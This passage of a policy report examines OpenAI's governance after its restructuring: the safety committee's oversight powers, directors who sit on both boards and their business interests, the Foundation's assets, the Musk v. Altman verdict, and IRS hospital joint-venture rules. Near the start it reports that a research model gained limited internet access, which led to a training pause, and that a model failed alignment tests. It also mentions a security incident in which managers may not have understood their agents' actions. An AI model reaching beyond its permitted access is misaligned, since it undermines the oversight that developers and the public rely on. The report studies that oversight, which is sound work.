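A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). In between, Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves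 new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

OpenAI announced the pauses in the company's name, and the people who spoke about slowing down or shelving a model were managers. This suggests that managers made the decisions, but the SSC may still have influenced them. Managers who expect the committee to block a model have good reason to withdraw it first, and they may prefer to present the decision as their own. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether the SSC has a credible veto or is never consulted. The committee's minutes would show which is true, but OpenAI has not published them.

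The company also had reasons for caution unrelated to the Foundation. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, so even an ordinary company might have paused its training after July.

The release of Astra is more revealing than the pauses. The Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for models at the Critical level, and it committed OpenAI to updating the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found in early September that OpenAI had placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity without making the update. On 18 August, OpenAI had promised new safeguards and a revised framework, and it was using stronger protections for Astra in the meantime. By 11 September, it had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra.

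The SSC had the power to hold Astra back until OpenAI had written rules for that kind of model, but whether it considered doing so is unclear. It may have examined the improvised safeguards and found them good enough, which would be defensible. But a nonprofit that lets a company write its safety rules after building the product gives up one of its few chances to object before money is at stake.

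OpenAI has since tightened its procedure. A model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release. The first review could extend oversight to the stage at which the July incident happened, if the SSC takes part in it or at least sees the results.

### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's board had ten members in the summer of 2026, and Kolter was the only one who did not also sit on the company's board. On 21 July, the day it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, would join both boards.

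On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. He will take no part in matters involving OpenAI at the center, or in any of its model evaluations.

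Christiano has technical knowledge that most of the committee's members lack. He can read a safety assessment without asking the company's managers to explain it, and he knew the field's worst-case arguments before he joined. If the committee's other members have not changed, two of its five members now serve only the Foundation, up from one of four, and dual directors still have the majority.

His appointment does not quite match the wording of the 2025 agreements. Under paragraph 14 of the memorandum, a "current" director would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. OpenAI likewise said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving there exclusively. Read literally, this required one of the directors who sat on both boards to leave the company's board. None did, and the Foundation added a new director instead.

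| Foundation board | Dual directors | All directors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 | 8 | 88% |
| After the July 2026 appointments | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| After Christiano's appointment | 9 | 11 | 82% |
| If a dual director had also left the company's board | 8 | 11 | 73% |

The literal reading would have made little difference to the votes, since dual directors would have kept a large majority. It might also have produced a worse result, because having an existing director give up one seat would not have added any AI expertise. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment published a year after the restructuring, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, but calls it "the bare minimum" and suspects that OpenAI was responding to bad publicity about safety.

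That suspicion may be right, but what Christiano can do as a director matters more than why he was appointed. He can ask managers hard questions and record his objections. If he resigned in protest, people who work on AI safety would notice, which gives the company some reason to listen to him. But the other committee members can outvote him, and on the board, he and Kolter can be outvoted by nine directors who are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

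### The directors' business interests

Trial evidence and research by watchdog groups show that many of the directors who sit on both boards have another stake in OpenAI's growth, which makes the overlap a bigger problem.

| Director | Business connection |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Owns about $1.7 billion of Helion Energy, a fusion company in talks to sell power to OpenAI, and shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips |
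| Adam D'Angelo | Owns shares in Cerebras, and runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the 2025 agreements. *OpenAI Report Card* lists the contract as an example of "self-dealing" and says that Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Such stakes give the directors who hold them a private interest in these deals, but the stakes alone don't show that OpenAI paid too much or that anyone voted on a contract from which they would profit.

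Some of these interests are more troubling than others. A bank that uses ChatGPT may want the newest model soon, but it could also be badly harmed by an insecure one. Suppliers of chips and electricity benefit more straightforwardly from OpenAI's expansion. D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras matter most for safety because he was one of the SSC's first members under the new structure. The committee may have to decide whether to ask for a long pause in training, which could reduce how much computing power OpenAI needs.

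In June 2026, before Vélez and Vince joined, OpenAI described every director except Altman as independent. It has a reasonable case under a narrow test that excludes only employees and managers, as Not For Private Gain acknowledges. Under a strict test that excluded everyone in the table, only three of the company's nine directors would count as independent (Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman), two short of the majority the agreements require.

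### A rich charity with few overseers

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year it held assets worth about $167 billion, more than any other American charity, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's account of 1 December. About $140.2 billion was equity in the company. The other $26.8 billion was the value of rights to further shares, the first public indication of what the Foundation's warrant might be worth.

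The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in commitments over about eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars. Critics still find this slow. American law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, which would come to more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. But Altman told an interviewer in August that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, money spent preparing for AGI is worth more now than later.

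The shortage of staff for oversight is harder to excuse. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. They included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, who leads its grants for resilience to AI risks, and Jacob Trefethen, who leads its work on diseases. In September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation worked full-time on supervising the company or supporting the SSC. The Foundation also had no chief executive, and seems not to have appointed one since. On 1 October its home page listed three grant programmes, for life sciences, AI resilience and civil society.

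A lack of money can't explain the gap. Hiring 20 specialists for the SSC at an average of $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the grants the Foundation approved in those eight months of 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what free staff and resources the company has provided under paragraph 13, because the services agreement is not public.

The committee could have a small team choose which of the OpenAI safety department's findings to check, much as an auditor tests a sample of a company's accounts. This would avoid duplicating the work of 200 people, which would be wasteful. It would also address a reply OpenAI could make, and which Taylor's testimony points toward, that the committee doesn't need a second safety department.

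Because the SSC depends on the company's teams, it is also exposed to reorganisations it doesn't control. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). *OpenAI Report Card* nevertheless counts it among four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved. Kolter had testified in May that other teams were continuing some of the work of two of the four, which studied superintelligence and readiness for AGI. None of the Foundation's six reserved powers covers how the company organises its safety staff.

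Outside experts could give the SSC a source of information besides the company's managers, especially if they reported to it directly. In November OpenAI began what it calls embedded assessments, in which researchers from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work on site to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for publishing results, disclosing conflicts of interest and resolving disputes.

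### The missing report and the scorecards

OpenAI Group had not published its first annual report on the mission by early September 2026, and seems not to have published it by early December, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary.

Not For Private Gain wants the first report to include the contract that defines "safety and security", the dates on which the SSC delayed a model, and the number of people who support the committee. It also asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 deal with the Pentagon. The answer would show whether military uses count as a safety matter or as ordinary business, which the published agreements don't specify. OpenAI could answer most of these questions in a few pages without revealing anything about its technology.

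The lack of information limits what any scorecard can establish. In September, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments and found that OpenAI had clearly met five. It presumed that OpenAI had met another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. The remaining seven were in doubt.

| Commitment, with paragraph of the memorandum | Not For Private Gain's finding | OpenAI's position, or later events |
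|---|---|---|
| Mission-only rule on safety (8) | Potentially noncompliant | OpenAI says the SSC is overseeing the investigation of the July incident |
| Protecting teenagers and others (12) | Partially compliant | OpenAI has introduced parental controls and a ChatGPT for teenagers |
| Free resources for the Foundation (13) | Potentially noncompliant | Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety |
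| Second director who serves only the Foundation (14) | To be determined | The Foundation appointed Christiano |
| Independent majority on the company's board (15) | Potentially noncompliant | OpenAI described every director but Altman as independent |
| Board committees made up of independent directors (16) | Uncertain | OpenAI had not publicly confirmed by September that they existed |
| Annual report (17) | To be determined | None seems to have appeared |

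OpenAI has clearly met five of its commitments. It has kept its headquarters in California, left the Class N stock with the Foundation, kept the mission unchanged, published the OpenAI Charter and let the SSC require safeguards. Outsiders can easily check the first four, which concern rights, wording or location. The evidence for the fifth comes from Kolter's testimony. Most of the commitments that OpenAI may not have met concern independence, staff and information, which determine whether the Foundation can use its rights.

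*OpenAI Report Card* grades more harshly. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements on control of the company "but not the intent", and accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its annual tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. OpenAI said it had rephrased the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and still planned to achieve this mainly by trying to build safe AGI. Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, found no change to the mission since October 2025. The rewording is therefore weak evidence of a broken promise, although it may reflect OpenAI's priorities.

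The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's safety rules. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with a California law on advanced AI and with European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it "watered-down" because it says only that OpenAI may consult outside experts and applies mostly to released models. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that some of its internal practices go beyond the law. These claims are compatible, but California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each failure to follow the new framework, while the stricter promises in the older one depend on OpenAI's own discipline and on the SSC. A critic might therefore expect the committee to enforce the older framework most firmly where the law does not, and the release of Astra gave it an early opportunity to do so.

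### The attorneys general as monitors

California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and can demand documents that could show what the SSC knew, such as the committee's minutes and the company's reports to it. The 2025 agreements make the inquiry easier. Without them, the state would have had to argue that careless testing breached a general duty to a charitable purpose. Now it can also examine whether OpenAI kept specific promises about safety, staff and information.

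The agreements also require regular meetings, which have left less of a public record. Bonta's office could have questioned the company's senior managers several times before July, but neither side has published how often they met or what they discussed. If the managers did not yet understand what their agents were doing, they could not have told the officials much. The attorney general's information would then have been limited in the same way as the SSC's, since both came from the same people.

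Other authorities have taken action too. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms to its users. Ten state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before any share offering, and a House of Representatives committee opened its own investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. The job of making sure the Foundation's directors put the mission first still belongs to California and Delaware, not to these bodies, which enforce consumer and securities law.

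### What a share offering could change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share offering in June 2026, as AP (2026) reported. In August its chief financial officer told employees that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner.

A listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation could keep its Class N stock and protect it with its reserved powers. Not For Private Gain calls on the Foundation to publish any approval it gives under those powers, and on OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing. The risk is that the Foundation's board will agree to weaker terms to make the shares easier to sell. Nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the company that would raise money from the listing.

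New shares would also make it easier for other shareholders to remove a director. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion, and Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of it was spent on new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 22.3%. Removing a director requires a two-thirds majority. With one vote per share, that would then take about 86% of the other shareholders' votes, down from 90%. If further share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, it would take about 78%.

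A listing would also affect OpenAI's employees. In November 2023, many of them were waiting for a single chance to sell their shares. In a listed company, they could normally sell on any trading day, so a dispute between the board and the managers would no longer threaten a once-a-year payout. But if the SSC halted an important model, the share price could fall within minutes, and employees who held shares would know how much they had lost.

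If OpenAI sold shares to the public, investors would at least learn more about how the Foundation uses its power, because public companies have to describe who controls them and disclose significant dealings with their directors. OpenAI might therefore have to tell shareholders some of what it has not yet told the public, whose interests the Foundation is supposed to serve.

A stock market listing could also let more shareholders sue over how the directors balance profit and public benefit. Suing now requires 2% of the shares, worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Once the company is listed, $2 million worth would be enough.

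## Musk v. Altman: who can take a charity to court

Elon Musk sued OpenAI and his cofounders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in August 2024, almost nine years after the three had helped found it as a charity. He accused them of using his charitable donations to build a business for private gain. Few such cases get far, because the law lets very few people sue over how a charity's directors behave. Musk's case reached a jury, which found in May 2026 that he had sued too late. The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

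### Who may sue

A charitable trust is property that someone must use for a particular charitable purpose. In California, only the attorney general could enforce one until 1964, when the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" could also sue, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one office. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard Musk's case, reviewed this history in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

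Donors were slower to gain the right to sue. The American Law Institute's 1959 summary of trust law excluded the settlor, the person who creates a trust, from those who may sue. In 2005 a California appeals court nevertheless let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, because the university had taken the money but failed to hire anyone qualified. The institute's 2012 summary lists settlors among those who may sue.

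California has a separate rule for self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a charity's director has a material financial interest. The attorney general may sue, and so may the charity, its members, its directors and officers, and relators, who are private persons suing with the attorney general's permission. Any plaintiff other than the attorney general must make the attorney general a party to the case.

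Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had joined his suit, failed this test. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed their self-dealing claim in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) because neither still held a position at OpenAI. They had asked Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, for relator status, but he had not replied. The court therefore did not examine whether OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its directors had invested were fair.

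The rule disadvantages dissenting directors. A board that chooses its own members can vote out a director who objects to a deal, and one who has not sued before being removed may no longer be able to sue as a director.

### Why the law keeps the circle small

The *Holt* court wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public. OpenAI's charity is supposed to benefit all of humanity, so if every beneficiary could sue, anyone who disliked a new model could take the charity's directors to court. The charity would have to spend money and time on its defence, and its directors might avoid sensible risks. Trustees are a safer group of plaintiffs because there are few of them and they already have a duty to manage the charity.

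Private plaintiffs may also have motives that have little to do with the charity. Musk founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023, and he offered to buy OpenAI's assets while his case was under way. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field.

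But when few others can sue, enforcement depends largely on the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general opened her review of OpenAI in October 2024, more than five years after the nonprofit had moved its staff and technology into the capped-profit company. Delaware and California then negotiated over OpenAI's future structure and did not ask a court whether the earlier transfer had been lawful. An attorney general may have good reasons to settle, but usually nobody else can then get a court to rule on the question.

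### Did Musk's gifts create a trust?

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, although the 2025 order put the figure above $44 million. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and another $12.7 million covered office rent until September 2020. He signed no gift agreement, so his case rested on emails and text messages. In September 2017 he told the other founders that he would stop paying unless they made "a firm commitment" to remain a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

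Musk's right to sue depended on what his gifts were for. A gift for a charity's general purposes belongs to the charity outright, but a gift for a specific purpose can create a trust, which the donor may enforce. OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no trust to enforce and no standing to sue. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, meaning free for others to use and modify.

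In late 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's conversion until a trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025, calling the existence of a trust a "toss-up" and noting evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. But she also wrote that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a business would cause serious and irreparable harm, and she offered a fast trial.

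Commentators disagreed about what the order meant. In *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, the journalist Garrison Lovely treated Musk's standing as the main obstacle and thought the core claim might succeed if someone with clear standing brought it. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* identifies the doubt as whether a trust existed. The order supports the second reading, since Gonzalez Rogers accepted Musk's standing as a settlor for the purposes of the motion. But the two questions overlap, because a donor who has not created a trust is not a settlor. Fortune (2025) reported that without a trust, Musk would have had no standing to challenge the conversion.

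The refusal may still have helped the people trying to keep the nonprofit in control. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford took the order to mean there "might well be a serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). Two months later OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general were already pressing it to do so, and their influence is hard to separate from the threat of a trial.

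### What the court decided about donors

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled more fully on standing, holding that Musk could sue both as a settlor and because he had a special interest in the trust, assuming one existed. She rejected OpenAI's argument that his donations were too general. A gift to a hospital for medical research can create a trust even though the hospital already does research, and she reasoned that a donor could similarly require a nonprofit to stay a nonprofit. Whether Musk had done so was a question for the trial.

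OpenAI also objected that much of Musk's money had passed through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsor takes legal ownership of a gift and then follows the donor's advice about which charity should receive it. OpenAI said Musk had given up any legal interest when he gave up ownership, and cited a case in which a donor failed to win the right to sue such a fund over its fees. Gonzalez Rogers found that case different because Musk was suing the charity that received the money, and the funds had sent it there on his advice. She wrote that if an intermediary removed the right to sue, many charitable trusts would become much harder to enforce.

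She also applied California law, although OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, because the charity's assets and main activities were in California. These rulings could help other large donors. But a federal trial judge's view of state law does not bind California courts, and OpenAI argued that those courts had never fully adopted the 2012 rule on settlors. The rulings also don't help most people who care about OpenAI's mission, because they gave it no money.

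### The trial and the verdict

Musk's amended complaint had 26 claims. The judge postponed those concerning competition law to a second phase. Just before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Two claims remained against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that one should fairly give back). Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

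The judge divided the trial into liability and remedies stages and gave the jury only an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. The trial began on 27 April 2026. Musk's lawyers argued that the company had taken over the charity, as if a museum's gift shop had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had given his money without conditions and had supported a for-profit company as long as he could control it.

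On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that both claims had been filed too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's findings as the court's own, Gold and Delouya reported, and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether anyone had breached it or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly. They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk's own conduct, including his attempts to hire its staff, should bar him from winning. Law360 therefore went too far when it wrote that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI of breaching the trust.

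Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers promised a short written ruling. Later press coverage does not make clear whether she has issued it or whether Musk has filed his appeal. The second phase could delay the appeal, because a federal appeal normally must wait until the trial court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.

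*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult to win because the timing of Musk's suit was a question of fact. Appeals courts correct mistakes of law more readily than they reject findings of fact, and the judge had said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial, not a ruling that OpenAI had broken its promises.

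### When the clock started

Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, starting when he discovered or should have discovered the alleged wrong. He filed in August 2024, so his trust claim was too late if the three years began before August 2021.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect a swindle, by his own testimony, and stops his quarterly gifts |
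| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for a for-profit company |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the capped-profit company |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| **August 2021** | **Cut-off for the trust claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
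| August 2024 | Musk sues |

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and he could not have known the full extent until the 2023 deal. He had some evidence for this. In March 2019 Altman told him that investors in the new company understood they "should never expect a profit". Gonzalez Rogers found nothing to suggest that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was, or that the nonprofit had transferred nearly all its assets. The 2023 deal capped Microsoft's return but let the cap rise every year. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) describes Musk's argument that the investment had removed the caps.

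The jurors gave no reasons, but Musk's comment in September 2020 must have hurt his case. Almost a year before the cut-off, he publicly described the charity as captured by its largest investor, so he already had reason to start asking questions.

### Certainty or a second look?

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the verdict was "substantive", not technical, because Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. There is a good case for a deadline even without that accusation. Microsoft invested $13 billion, and thousands of people accepted jobs or shares, on the understanding that OpenAI's structure was lawful. Witnesses also had to try to remember conversations from ten years earlier. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* points out that undoing the 2025 restructuring would have made OpenAI's governance and its ability to raise money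 uncertain. It might also have disrupted the safety commitments that the attorneys general had just obtained.

A filing deadline works less well when a charity moves away from its mission in small steps. A donor who sued in March 2019 would have faced a young company that promised to put its mission ahead of profit and was under a nonprofit's full legal control. Most judges would have wanted evidence of harm before acting. By 2023 harm was easier to argue, but a court could hold that the donor should have noticed the problem in 2019. A charity's leaders may therefore be safer from a lawsuit if they change the charity slowly than if they convert it in one transaction.

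Courts could reduce this problem by treating each major step as a separate breach with its own deadline for suing. A donor could then challenge a new transfer of assets without reopening deals that investors had relied on for years. This would not have helped Musk much, since he wanted to undo the whole structure, including the parts he had known about since 2019.

The attorney general has more time than private plaintiffs, because Section 12596 of California's Government Code allows ten years for actions to enforce a charitable trust. A claim over the transfer of March 2019 could in principle remain open until 2029. This makes a short deadline for private plaintiffs easier to defend, but only if the attorney general is willing to sue. Having approved OpenAI's new structure in 2025, the attorney general is unlikely to go to court over how the old one began.

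### What came out under oath

Musk lost, but the public learned more about OpenAI's capped-profit years from his lawsuit than from any regulator. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the trial included hundreds of pieces of evidence. The testimony about the 2023 dismissal and the SSC was only part of what became public.

Some of the evidence answers questions that OpenAI's announcements left open. OpenAI's representative testified that in 2019 the nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit company. The January 2026 order also gives the limits on Microsoft's returns.

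| Microsoft's investment | Maximum return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion (2021) | $12 billion | 6 |
| $10 billion (2023) | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The three limits add up to $92 billion, the return Microsoft was aiming for in its planning documents from early 2023, so it was hoping to earn the maximum. The order also confirms the press reports of a 20% annual increase, at least for the largest investment.

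OpenAI's representative also testified that investors had to receive "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit shared in the remaining returns. This is the first official indication of C, the total of the capped claims, but it is only a minimum and may not include later investments. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the charity gained from exchanging its old claim for a 26% stake only if C was above about $370 billion. The testimony therefore does not establish whether the charity got a fair price.

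Other documents show that in February 2022 Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that aimed, in part, to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control". OpenAI didn't publicly announce such a plan until almost three years later. The stated reason was to reduce the legal risk that the charity would improperly benefit private parties. Still, OpenAI's chief executive was discussing an end to the board's authority with its largest investor well before the board dismissed him. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer had wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans.

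In private notes from November 2017 that were also embarrassing, Brockman wrote that he could not say the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a b-corp (a kind of for-profit company) three months later, "then it was a lie". He also testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The notes help show what he was thinking in 2017, but a founder can have doubts about a structure and still keep it for good reasons. OpenAI operated without a for-profit arm for more than a year afterwards.

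The lawsuit was a poor way to learn about safety. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI risks and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about them, because the case concerned a trust. The disclosures also depended on a plaintiff who could afford years of litigation against some of the country's best-paid lawyers. Few donors could have afforded that, and a poorer plaintiff might have settled before the documents became public.

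### What each kind of plaintiff can win

Musk asked for up to $150 billion, which OpenAI and Microsoft would have paid to the OpenAI Foundation, not to him. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026).

Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's $38 million in donations, about 3,500 times that amount. Before the trial, OpenAI had asked the judge to exclude four of Wazzan's opinions (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Pretrial Order No. 2*, 2026). Wazzan had been testifying for an hour in the remedies stage when the jury returned its verdict, so the court never decided how much of a company's value should be attributed to an early gift.

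Even a complete victory would have benefited the charity less than the $150 billion claim suggests. If OpenAI Group had paid the full amount, the Foundation's 26% stake in the company would have lost $39 billion in value, leaving a net gain of about $111 billion. The company would also have had to find the money while borrowing and selling shares to build data centres. A judge who removed Altman would have faced the same difficulty as the board in 2023, because the court couldn't have made the staff stay.

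The attorneys general pursued different goals and got different results.

| | Musk's lawsuit | The attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Sought up to $150 billion for the Foundation and won nothing | Accepted a 26% stake and a warrant in exchange for the old claim |
| Leadership | Sought to remove Altman and Brockman | Left both in place |
| Structure | Sought to dismantle the for-profit company | Allowed the restructuring on about 20 conditions |
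| Evidence | Put sworn testimony and internal documents before the public | Published the agreements but little of what they had learned |
| Later supervision | Would have needed further court orders | Have regular meetings, advance notice of major changes and the power to sue |

An attorney general can bargain over more of a charity's future than a donor can. Musk could enforce only the conditions he said he had attached to his gifts, which concerned open-source technology and nonprofit status. He had no obvious claim to a safety committee with the power to halt a release. Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware could ask for one because they represented the public's interest in the whole charity. They can also go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises.

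Private plaintiffs are more useful when an official would rather not sue. They needn't worry about a company leaving the state, and they can insist on a public trial. An attorney general can grant relator status, which lets a private party pay for a case while the state keeps some control over how it ends. Bonta had understandable reasons not to give that role to a competitor of OpenAI. A former director or a group of smaller donors would have been more suitable, though they would have needed someone to pay the lawyers.

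## Hospital joint ventures: how tax law tests a charity's control

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can also withdraw a charity's tax exemption if the charity lets a business partner take over its work. In the 1990s, charitable hospitals were moving all their operations into ventures with for-profit chains and wanted to remain exempt, so the IRS had to decide how much control a charity must keep. The IRS and the courts considered much more than the number of board seats.

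### Why hospitals wanted partners

*Whole Hospital Joint Ventures*, an IRS training text by Salins, Kindell and Friedlander, describes hospitals under pressure to form networks large enough to win contracts with insurers and bargain with suppliers. For-profit chains offered them money and a network. In a typical joint venture, each side owned half and chose half of the board, and a subsidiary of the chain managed the hospital.

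This was a cheap way for the chain to grow. If a charity put in a hospital worth $100 million and the chain put in one worth $50 million, the chain would add $50 million in cash to make the shares equal. It could then report the revenue of both hospitals as its own. A critic quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS rules on hospital partnerships* complained that the chains got as much control as full owners for half the price of a takeover.

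These ventures created a tax problem because most of them were partnerships for tax purposes. A partnership's activities count as its partners' own, so the IRS treated a charity that had put its only hospital into one as doing whatever the partnership did. If more than an insubstantial part of that work served private interests, the charity could lose its tax exemption.

The IRS had once opposed all such partnerships, reasoning that a charity managing a partnership would have to look after its investors. It lost that argument in 1980, when the US Tax Court let a nonprofit theatre company raise money for a play by taking on investors as limited partners. One reason was that the investors had no control over the theatre. The hospital chains, by contrast, had half the votes and ran the hospitals.

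### Two invented hospitals

*Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) explains the IRS's position using two hypothetical charities, A and D. Each puts its hospital and all its other operating assets into a venture with a for-profit company. A keeps its tax exemption, but D loses it.

| | Charity A (stays exempt) | Charity D (loses exemption) |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Chooses 3 of 5 | Chooses 3 of 6 |
| Directors' duty | Community health comes before the owners' profit | No binding charitable duty |
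| Decisions reserved for the board | Budgets, payouts, key executives, contracts above a set size, buying or selling facilities, types of service, the manager's contract | Budgets, payouts above a minimum, key executives, unusually large contracts |
| Manager | An unrelated company, whose contract renews only if both sides agree | The partner's subsidiary, which can renew its own contract |

A's three directors can pass a motion without the partner's votes, while D's three can only block one. To open a clinic the community needs, D must persuade at least one director chosen by a company that may care more about profit. When the two sides disagree, the management company keeps running the hospital as before, which suits the partner because it owns that company.

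The IRS also considered that D's directors would rely mainly on the venture's two top executives for information, and both executives used to work for the partner. The same weakness left OpenAI's board uninformed about ChatGPT.

Both A and D planned to spend their shares of the profits on grants for community health and care for the poor. The plan didn't change D's result, because a charity that gives up control of its hospital can't make up for it by giving away the income.

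Because D is worse than A on every line of the table, the ruling gives less guidance on cases in between, such as a charity with half the votes, a strong charitable duty and an independent manager. The ruling still had an immediate effect. California Healthline's *Hospital Joint Ventures* reported that no whole-hospital venture had yet been found to comply, and that several had collapsed. Observers doubted that for-profit companies would want a venture in which they had less than equal control.

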